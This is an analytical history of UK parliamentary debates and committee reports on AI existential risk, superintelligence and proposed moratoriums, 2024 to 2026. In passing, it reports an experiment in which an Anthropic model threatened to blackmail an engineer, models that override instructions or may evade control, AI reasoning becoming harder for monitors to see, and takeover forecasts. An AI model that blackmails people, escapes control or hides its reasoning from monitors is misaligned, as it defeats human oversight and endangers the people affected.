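The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election, so Rishi Sunak's ministers never had to respond to it. The report still listed existential risk twelfth. The MPs now said the risk might not be an immediate concern but policymakers should not ignore it. They were more worried by suggestions that some companies had not let the new AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

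Their advice on the black box problem matters more for existential risk than their section on the subject. They recommended accepting that nobody would be able to explain some models and checking the outputs instead. That is sensible for software that screens job applicants, but Cohen had told Metcalfe that this method would not help much with a system capable of hiding what it is doing.

### The Lords choose three years

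On 24 July 2023 Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who sits as an independent, opened a debate on advanced AI in the upper house (House of Lords, 2023). He borrowed an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who held that the small chance of a disastrous climate justified spending a lot of money now. Ravensdale wanted Parliament to treat superintelligence the same way. He compared superintelligence to the fleet of Cortés, which appeared off Mexico in 1519 and within months had ended a civilisation that had no reason to expect it.

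Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, spoke next. Her committee had just begun an inquiry into large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and had not yet questioned a witness. She said that "scaremongering about the future" must not distract from today's opportunities and risks, and that the committee would examine how the models were likely to develop over the next three years.

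Other peers disagreed about whether this was scaremongering. Lord Fairfax of Cameron spent his five-minute speech on "the possible extinction of humanity" and asked who would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5 per cent chance of crashing. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, thought the risk should not be lightly dismissed. Lord St John of Bletso had heard on a podcast that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction through loss of control, but he himself saw no existential threat while AI remained narrow. Lord Giddens, a sociologist, doubted that machines could replace the social institutions on which science depends. Lord Rees, the astronomer, worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about the failure of networks everyone had come to rely on, a failure he thought could be as bad as a pandemic.

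Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied that the government was "taking action to establish the right guardrails", according to Akin Gump's *House of Lords Debates AI* (2023). He cited the March white paper, which predated the statement on extinction.

At the committee's first hearing on 12 September, Stowell repeated that it wanted to look at "the here and now" rather than necessarily the future. Ian Hogarth of the government's AI taskforce gave evidence for looking further ahead. He said in the session, published as the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that the computing power available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. He added that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. If he had to choose, he would call AI underhyped, because people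 do not intuitively grasp exponential growth.

A short horizon has advantages, because forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they go, and a committee that sticks to the next few years can tell ministers what to do about voice cloning or copyright. But it works badly for a danger that takes longer than that to prepare for. At the same hearing Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, recalled that 12 years had passed between the first IVF birth in 1978 and the Act that regulated the field. If AI legislation took even half as long, Parliament would have to start before the danger fell within the committee's three-year horizon.

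The focus on large language models also narrowed the inquiry. Stuart Russell told the peers that these models were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence but "a piece of the puzzle". Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk "from large language models". A committee studying only those models could report both answers accurately and still say little about what companies might build next.

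### Catastrophic and existential risk

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses. The committee measured danger on the scale in the government's National Risk Register, which runs from "minor", with up to eight deaths, to "catastrophic", with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. On that scale a disaster that killed 2,000 people would fall in the same category as one that killed everybody, so the committee dealt with existential risk separately.

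The peers described three plausible routes to catastrophe: help with making a biological or chemical weapon, much more powerful tools for cyberattack, and the sudden failure of a model built into electricity, water or military systems. In paragraph 140 they judged that such catastrophes were "not likely within three years" but that nobody could rule them out. More worryingly, they wrote in paragraph 141 that there were "no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities" that would result in catastrophe. They saw "no cause for panic" but thought this "intelligence blind spot" deserved sober consideration.

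That finding came from Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. She told the committee that experts understood the warning signs of a pandemic well, but that nobody had spelled out the equivalent for the worst AI risks. The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe and the warning signs of each "as an immediate priority". It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and said that relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be naïve.

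The committee gave existential risk seven paragraphs, which mentioned both gradual over-reliance on AI and misaligned systems. It found a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising, and concluded that they were "almost certain" not to do so within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. It said the government had a duty to "monitor all eventualities" but must not let this distract it from opportunities and more immediate risks. The peers added that "we hope concerns about existential risk will decline".

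The three-year judgement was reasonable. The ten-year one went well beyond the period the committee set out to study, and the evidence for it was weak. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had said that current systems were very different from any that could pose such a risk, but that is little evidence about the systems of 2034. Some surveys gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. Russell said that current systems could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he "could not say with any certainty" that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this.

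British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If the peers meant it that way, they were leaving at least a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years. They probably did not, since they also wrote "remote chance". But the committee had just found that there were no warning indicators for lesser disasters, so it needed to explain why it was so confident that an existential one was unlikely.

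In the executive summary, the part most ministers and journalists read, the committee was blunter still, writing that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers". The seven paragraphs contain neither the word "exaggerated" nor an argument to support it.

### Rebalancing toward opportunity

The committee mainly complained that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The government had disbanded its AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation while turning its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had reviewed the AI industry for an earlier government, told the peers that the government had pivoted into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The committee asked for "a more positive vision", with more computing power, more support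 for university spin-outs and a study of whether Britain should acquire its own language model.

They had a serious argument that safety required this. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, which works on open models, said the people best able to test advanced AI usually learned how by building it, so a country without an AI industry would soon run short of them. McLean, however, thought the government's work was still balanced and only the rhetoric had changed. The committee's figures somewhat support her. The institute had a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade, while ministers had announced £1.4 billion for supercomputers and other computing power in 2023 alone.

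The peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had taken office. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records Stowell saying that "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities". She still wanted better early warning of catastrophe, and was pleased that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions on a register of AI risks and had published senior figures' conflicts of interest. Baroness Wheatcroft, another committee member, recalled that the Conservative government had thought it too early for a national language model.

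Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, made the fullest case against the committee. He counted seven paragraphs on existential risk among the 259 in its report. He had once asked Geoffrey Hinton, in the same building, what the good news was, and Hinton replied after some thought, "It's a good time to be 76." Strasburger said he was "not happy to rely on hope". A low probability did not reassure him, because humanity would get no second chance.

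Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour member of the committee, said that he had disagreed from the start. According to him, Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford computer scientist who advised the inquiry, had urged members when it began to focus on the positive. Griffiths compared himself to Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*. He also told the story of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was not building an atomic bomb, and said that Parliament needed to hear from scientists like him. Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had joined the committee after it reported, agreed with much of the report but said that superintelligence would carry far greater risks than any existing system and needed guard-rails.

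Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that experts "hotly debated" the existential threat. He quoted Yann LeCun, who thought it preposterous, and Hinton, who thought it was time to confront it, and placed Demis Hassabis between them. This was accurate but did not tell Strasburger what the government believed. Vallance said that a central team was monitoring AI risks and that, in the long term, it must also consider whether "autonomous harm" would emerge. He promised binding requirements for the few companies building the most advanced models. On mandatory safety testing, however, he defended the voluntary approach as "the correct one", although the committee had thought it naïve to rely on it.

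### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain so much influence over their regulators that the rules end up serving them. Critics of the warnings about extinction suspect AI founders of seeking regulatory capture by using the warnings to push for licences and safety rules that rich companies can afford but small rivals cannot.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that large AI businesses must not become a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that the same businesses would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", but his concern was slightly different. He said in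 oral evidence that big companies wanted to keep their models closed to avoid disruption by newcomers, and added that there were also important concerns about bad actors getting hold of open models.

The committee concluded that the risk of capture was "real and growing". Its best evidence was the government's dependence on outsiders. Hogarth had told the peers in September that when he arrived at the technology department, he found one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a doctorate to advise the Secretary of State. Hogarth himself had invested in AI companies. The committee said there was no suggestion of a link between his investments and the turn toward safety, but it wanted officials in such posts to confirm publicly within six months that they had dealt with their conflicts of interest. It did not identify any British rule that founders had obtained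 by talking about extinction, and could hardly have done so, because Britain had no licensing regime for advanced AI.

The usual reply is that people with no company to protect give the same warning. Cohen was a doctoral student, Russell is a university professor, and Hinton no longer worked for Google. In the July debate, Fairfax made the same charge against those who dismissed the risk, saying they were "transparently just talking their own commercial and corporate book". This was unfair to the academics among them, but Andreessen Horowitz does invest in AI companies that strict rules might hold back.

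Warnings from independent scientists are good evidence against the claim that founders invented the danger. A company can still use a sincere warning to push for rules that serve its own interests, but whether it succeeds depends mostly on how legislators write those rules. The committee wanted compulsory tests only for high-risk, high-impact models, and Stowell asked Vallance to make sure that the tests would not stifle new entrants. Such a law would mainly affect the companies whose motives the critics suspect.

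### The forecasts in late 2026

The committee's three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. By early December 2026 its central forecast had held, since Britain had suffered no AI catastrophe on the scale it defined. The best open models had also remained behind the best closed ones, as the committee predicted. The peers found no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment, and AI has spread gradually at work. Only a quarter of American businesses were using it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

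Their predictions about AI's capabilities were less accurate. They expected "some automation of model development", which greatly understated what happened at Anthropic. The company's securities filing said Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, according to Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Such automation has not accelerated progress everywhere. Google DeepMind told Decrypt that it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026).

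The peers also said that language models struggled with multi-step tasks, and thought some improvement within three years highly likely. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. At its launch, the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Finishing a freelance project is far easier than outwitting humanity, but it draws on the ability to carry out long plans, which Russell had told the committee was missing.

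Two of the three routes to catastrophe now look more open. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model from general release because of its skill at hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that had given evidence to the Lords, confirmed a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. The evidence on biology is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks and found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the core ones. But the study used models from mid-2025, and in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) Anthropic treated a newer model as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds, which covers known chemical and biological weapons.

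The blind spot in paragraph 141 remains, and in one respect it has grown. The AI Security Institute, which the peers had asked to find warning signs, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, one of the main things monitors watch.

Concerns about existential risk have not declined either, although the committee hoped they would. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). That period ends in late 2029, within the decade in which the Lords had thought such an outcome highly unlikely.

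## July 2024 to August 2026: the promised AI law, the human rights inquiry and the Lords debates on a moratorium

Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was a stronger promise than any Rishi Sunak had made. It also applied to companies that develop AI and not just those that use it, which matters to anyone worried about superintelligence. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the promise in the Lords that November. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee was still asking for an AI bill.

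Ministers delayed the promised bill without quite abandoning it. In October 2025 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a consultation on the bill was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. He also said, in evidence included in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), that the government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". He thought this far too narrow because it would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. People who feared superintelligence might have welcomed a bill about tomorrow's models, but none appeared.

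Businesses were also unhappy with the delay. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained in January 2026 that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed rules without knowing what they would be.

### Growth and security

The government put more effort into its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, a list of 50 commitments to get more of the economy using AI. Birtwistle said the plan did little to reduce the risks. He saw the same attitude when ministers asked regulators to explain how they would support growth, promised to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent, and replaced the chair of the competition regulator with a former Amazon executive.

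The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, the same month Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Kanishka Narayan, who became minister for AI that September, later told the human rights committee that AI increasingly had implications for national security and that ministers wanted these to be "front of mind" for the institute. He thought the new name might also have helped it recruit. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called the change inexplicable and said it muddled two distinct concepts.

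The institute appears to have kept working on existential risk despite its new name. It still studied whether models could evade human control, and it ran a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. According to Birtwistle, it dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. Critics of the Bletchley summit had feared that talk of extinction would crowd out work on bias, but the government cut that work while also saying less about extinction.

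Ministers also changed their reasons for caring about safety. Lord Leong, a government spokesman in the Lords, said in January 2026 that the government pursued AI safety with determination "because it is what unlocks opportunity", arguing that businesses and consumers would adopt AI only if they trusted it. Three weeks later Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, went further and said that leading in AI was the way to "keep us safest of all". The need for trust is a good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but a weak reason to worry about a system that works well until it escapes control, because customers would have no complaints before then.

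### ControlAI and the call for a prohibition

By the end of 2025, sympathetic legislators had new warnings to quote. In October Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, warned in his annual speech that AI might escape human control. The same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, told the Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it. The proposed ban had no end date, whereas the pause letter had called for a six-month halt and the 2023 statement on extinction had made no specific request of governments.

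The third warning came in December from the government's own institute, AISI, so peers who raised the subject could now cite two official bodies. AISI wrote that in a worst case, unintended behaviour by AI could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

Much of the organising was done by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Clement-Jones listed its proposals in the Lords:

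- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence;
- a prohibition on certain dangerous capabilities;
- a requirement that companies demonstrate safety before deployment;
- licences for advanced AI.

More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed the campaign, he said. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, said they wanted to prohibit superintelligence "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". A hundred is an impressive number for such a drastic idea, though well under a tenth of the members of the two Houses.

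ControlAI also helped with the speeches. Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on 8 January 2026 with a speech that he said the group had helped him prepare. In the same debate Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, said she understood from briefings by its advisers that nobody had a technical solution to the control problem. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, also Labour, thanked the group when he opened a second debate on 29 January, and so did Foster. None of the four said who funds ControlAI.

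Campaigners' help affects how much anyone should read into the number of speeches, although lobby groups brief legislators all the time and an argument is no worse because a campaigner supplied it. Peers kept using the same few examples, such as an experiment in which an Anthropic model threatened to blackmail an engineer, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. Baroness Cass, an independent, told colleagues on 8 January that she could discard some of her quotations because they had already heard them.

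### Four exchanges in the Lords

According to Hansard (2026), Fairfax used his speech to ask the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it. He told the peers that he had first raised the subject in the House in his twenties, after reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. He feared there were only about five years left to act, which Cass thought was optimistic.

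Hunt followed on 26 January with an oral question about plans to regulate the development of superintelligence. According to Hansard, Lloyd first answered that people were still debating the definition of superintelligence and "whether it is achievable". Clement-Jones asked how ministers could claim to take the issue seriously when, 18 months after the election, they had not even published a consultation. Lloyd replied that regulators were already acting, for example on data protection and medical devices. Three days later Hunt opened the debate on an international moratorium.

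On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when superintelligence would arrive. According to Hansard, Leong said that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. He then said that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its action plan.

Leong set aside the fear of existential risk while citing a forecast that general AI was four years away, whereas officials and scientists had set it aside in 2016 because they thought general AI was decades away.

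### For and against a moratorium

Speakers in the moratorium debate had about four minutes each. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer and engineer, said it would take "a superhuman effort" to speak intelligently in that time. The debate was still the most direct discussion of a moratorium that the Lords had yet held.

According to Hansard, Hunt began by arguing that companies were racing to build superintelligence because their rivals were, so none could safely slow down alone. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. That condition means the offer commits Hassabis to very little, but the purpose of a treaty is to get everyone to join in, and Hunt wanted the government to take Hassabis at his word.

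Hunt and his supporters relied heavily on precedents. He cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which he said every country had signed within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. That agreement was also much easier to reach than one on superintelligence would be, because manufacturers could sell substitutes.

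Britain's regulation of embryo research was a better precedent. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, pointed out on 8 January that Mary Warnock's committee had proposed its 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, so it settled the moral question before the technology required an answer. She asked for a similar commission on AI then and again on 26 January, and said that AISI studied what models do rather than what they should do. Hunt used the same example to argue that a country could gain a competitive advantage by setting limits early, as Britain had in embryology.

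Lord Strasburger said that reviews of expert opinion put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 to 20 per cent, and that even 1 per cent would be unthinkable in aviation. Fairfax had used a similar comparison in 2023. Strasburger admitted that a moratorium would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but saw no other hope. The Bishop of Hereford also supported a moratorium, arguing that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that nobody yet knew how to build the first two into a machine.

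The moratorium's opponents mostly accepted the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible while Donald Trump was President, because the United States would probably obstruct it. She wanted companies to report what they were developing and submit to audits. Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, judged a moratorium unenforceable. Lord Patel agreed that it would not work and feared losing medical discoveries. Only Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, objected on principle. He hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because inquiry and discovery were part of human nature.

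Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that a nuclear weapon takes a state's resources and a lot of visible infrastructure, yet North Korea still got one. He argued that superintelligence would take much less and be easier to hide. He thought whoever built it first would probably win everything, so he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it than about the West doing so.

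This is a serious objection to a halt by Britain or the West alone, but Hunt had asked about an international one. Markham also seems to have been wrong about how easy it would be to hide AI development. Goldsmith had explained three weeks earlier that the most advanced systems need state-of-the-art chips, that very few machines can make those chips, and that companies install the chips in enormous data centres. Governments could monitor the chips, the machines and the data centres, and he suggested that data centres might need emergency shutdown mechanisms like those of nuclear power stations. Markham's objection would become much stronger if later methods let someone build a dangerous system with far less computing power, but nobody discussed how long the chips would remain a bottleneck.

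Markham's belief that the first to build superintelligence wins everything also depends on the winner being able to control it, which Hunt's supporters doubted. If they are right, al-Qaeda would gain nothing by building it first, because it would kill everyone, including al-Qaeda.

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, feared dependence on American companies more than runaway AI capability, and cited a £240 million defence contract with Palantir. She said AI would evade control because people had built systems in which "no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and asked what would happen to services that relied on AI in a long power cut like the one that had just hit Berlin.

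### The official answer

Leong and Lloyd answered all four exchanges with much the same material.

| Part of the answer | What ministers said | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Experts disagree about what superintelligence is and when it might come | What the government would do if the early forecasts are right |
| AISI | It has tested more than 30 models and tracks whether AI could evade control | Who could stop a company from releasing a model that did badly |
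| Existing regulators | Ofcom, the data protection regulator and others deal with AI at the point of use | Who is responsible while a company is still developing a model |
| Opportunity | AI will bring growth, better public services and new skills | Whether these benefits require superintelligence |

Each part is true, and AISI in particular does valuable work, but together they do not answer Fairfax's requests or Hunt's question. In her reply on 29 January, Lloyd never used the word "moratorium", so peers did not learn whether the government opposed one in principle, thought it impractical or had not considered it. She ended her speech by discussing growth zones, data centres and a £500 million fund for British AI companies.

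The point about existing regulators is the weakest. Clement-Jones argued that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator, and on 8 January he interrupted Leong to ask whether the policy gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI had many layers, from infrastructure to data to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He personally doubted that a single bill could cover everything, but Labour's manifesto had not promised that. Ministers often said that "most" or "the vast majority" of AI should be regulated where people use it, which is compatible with separate rules for a handful of developers.

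Their answers also tended to stray from the question. On 3 February Viscount Colville of Culross asked whether Britain might copy a Californian requirement that developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong replied that the government must do more, citing its fund for AI companies, AI skills training for 10 million people, and support for small businesses. When Ritchie asked about superintelligence and jobs in the same exchange, Leong gave a much fuller reply about retraining and a new government unit for the future of work.

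### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, opened its inquiry into AI in July 2025, focusing particularly on privacy, discrimination and remedies for people who suffer harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. The inquiry's stated purpose, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, was to explore what regulation might safeguard human rights. Although extinction would end all human rights, a committee that starts from a list of rights will naturally think first about the ones that courts deal with every week.

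Its chair at the time, the independent peer Lord Alton of Liverpool, took warnings of existential risk seriously. In *joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, Alton (2025) wrote that he had quoted Hawking's and Hinton's warnings as context for the committee's work. His first panel was less interested. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, said people got "a little distracted" by artificial general intelligence, which was "not the issue here". He worried about chatbots that pass for human, and described one that gave people with eating disorders advice on cutting calories.

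On 17 December the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), which has the same title as October's, begins with Alton quoting Hawking's view that AI would redesign itself and supersede humans, who evolve slowly. Alton's committee let its witness answer, whereas Nicola Blackwood, who opened a 2016 hearing by mentioning Musk, moved on quickly to public misunderstanding.

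Yampolskiy said that no company had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence. He cited prediction markets that expected human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and thought superintelligence would come soon afterwards, when AI began to improve itself. Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative, asked how anyone could stop it. Yampolskiy admitted that no single tool would do, but he had some suggestions:

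1. Appeal to self-interest, since the head of an AI company gains nothing by killing everyone, including himself.
2. Let companies earn their money from narrow systems for particular problems, such as predicting the structure of proteins.
3. Tell the two kinds of research apart by their training data. A general system needs almost everything available, while one for biology might need only DNA.
4. Ban general superintelligence wherever a government has the power to.

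He conceded that these would at best delay the problem.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had read the introduction. He asked the witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten, and Yampolskiy said eleven. Swayne asked whether he should build a bunker, and Yampolskiy said bunkers would not help.

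Mollick gave a four or a five. He was more sceptical that anyone would build superintelligence, but said he did not need to be right, given the stakes, and that his five should not stop the committee from "listening to the 11s". To show how badly experts forecast AI, he said that in 2022 the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people in the field gave it 8 per cent, but two companies' systems won gold in 2025.

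When Lord Dholakia asked for two recommendations, Yampolskiy said the government should declare uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to national security and ban its development. Mollick recommended a body that could make policy quickly because it stayed close to the latest models, and public investment in a few useful areas such as AI tutors. A government could have adopted all four recommendations.

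### The minister's evidence

Narayan appeared on 25 February, just back from an AI summit in Delhi. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he welcomed a shift in the international conversation since Bletchley from "abstract, very long-term questions" to current harms, such as online violence against women and girls. He called Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people, whereas Delhi had drawn 250,000.

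Attendance is a fair measure of how widely people share a concern, but a poor measure of how serious the danger is. "Very long-term" was also an odd description, since Yampolskiy had given the same committee a date as early as 2027 and Leong had told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, then asked Narayan which regulators could stop a company from deploying a dangerous system. He mentioned data protection law's conditions for automated decisions, but said that in most areas regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti reminded him that three regulators had told the committee they could not reject a new AI product. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether the government had finished the survey of gaps in regulation that MPs first requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen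 a single such survey. He said he had looked for gaps in online safety, found one concerning chatbots, and was closing it.

Narayan started from a specific harm and asked whether the law already covered it. This works well for a chatbot that encourages suicide, because the victims' families can describe what happened, but it cannot work for a loss of control that would happen only once. He also saw no reason to put AISI on a statutory footing, since companies already gave it better access to unreleased models than any other government body in the world had.

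### "They cry wolf all the time"

On 14 April 2026 another committee of MPs heard the opposite complaint, that politicians believed AI companies' warnings too readily. It came from Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who had accused Sunak's government of entering a tunnel of safety. A week earlier Anthropic had said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. "We have heard this before; they cry wolf all the time," Hall said in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar announcement about a language model in February 2019. Hall accepted that the companies were being careful to some extent, but thought the warnings were also marketing, meant to persuade customers that they would have to buy the product to stay competitive.

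Nobody on the committee answered her directly. The next question was why she had called China "the good guy" on global governance, and the one after was about Britain's strengths in AI. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor beside her, agreed with her about the hype but said AI was one of the most transformative technologies people were ever likely to see. Near the end, the Liberal Democrat Charlie Maynard said there were "some big risks out there" and doubted that the government was serious enough about them. Hall told him that Britain should back the United Nations' work on AI governance.

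Hall was right about 2019, since OpenAI released that model within the year and no disaster followed. Mythos was a poor second example, because Epoch AI later confirmed that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws was a real advance. Her suspicion also applies only to people with something to sell, not to Yampolskiy or Hinton.

Despite her remark about wolves, her main recommendation was that independent testers should evaluate products before the companies release them, which was close to one of ControlAI's recommendations. She said that the companies could release anything they liked, and that this was like "running an experiment that we cannot undo".

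### What reached the human rights report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026. By then its chair was the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence that autumn. At the inquiry's first hearing, he had asked whether science fiction might be a guide to the future of AI, citing the film *Ex Machina*.

The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, much as it had planned. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the committee also covered models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict and systems that override their instructions, and that it cited a security incident at OpenAI that July.

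The committee recommended an AI bill that would ban some uses of AI. The proposed bans listed in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* include subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, misusing biometric data, and developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control. The details would follow a public consultation.

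This was much more than earlier committees had asked for. In 2016 the MPs had wanted a commission to advise on limits, and in 2024 the Lords had hoped that concern about existential risk would decline. The wording may go further than the moratorium Hunt had wanted, because it mentions general intelligence as well as superintelligence. Tarassenko had told the Lords in January that the next generation of leading models would probably reach the second of DeepMind's five levels of general AI, the fifth being superintelligence. A ban that began at a low level would cover products that companies were about to sell, but if it applied only to systems that might evade control, somebody would have to identify those systems before they were built. The hardest part of the policy is deciding which systems to ban, and the consultation would have to settle that.

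Two other recommendations bear on the same danger. The committee wanted AISI on a statutory footing, with developers obliged to submit powerful new models for testing, which Narayan had thought unnecessary. It also wanted a new oversight body that could block a system's launch or order its withdrawal, which would fill the gap Chakrabarti had found. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single regulator for every sector may lack specialist knowledge. That worry is reasonable for hospitals and law firms, but less so for superintelligence, on which no sector has its own experts.

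The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a version of Yampolskiy's ban, but few people would have noticed. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, gave subliminal techniques, profiling and biometric data as examples of what to prohibit. It did not mention superintelligence, general intelligence or extinction. The MPs of 2016 had also left the limits on AI out of their summary. Sobel said in the committee's release that the proposals were "fundamentally" about making sure people know when AI is being used in decisions that affect them.

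The omission is surprising because Amodei had published an essay two days earlier calling on the industry to slow down. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reported his fear that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm capable of taking over the entire internet. The article put this next to the committee's proposals on privacy and redress, but did not mention its proposal to ban the development of AI that might escape human control.

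The government had until 14 November to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments" and that the charity and other groups then wrote to the Prime Minister to complain.

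## September to December 2026: the UK bill to prohibit superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in the Commons to prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. His committee recommended its ban in mid-September. The government refused to support the bill. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, had taken office in July with other priorities, but by the end of November he was telling MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point".

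### The summer's incidents

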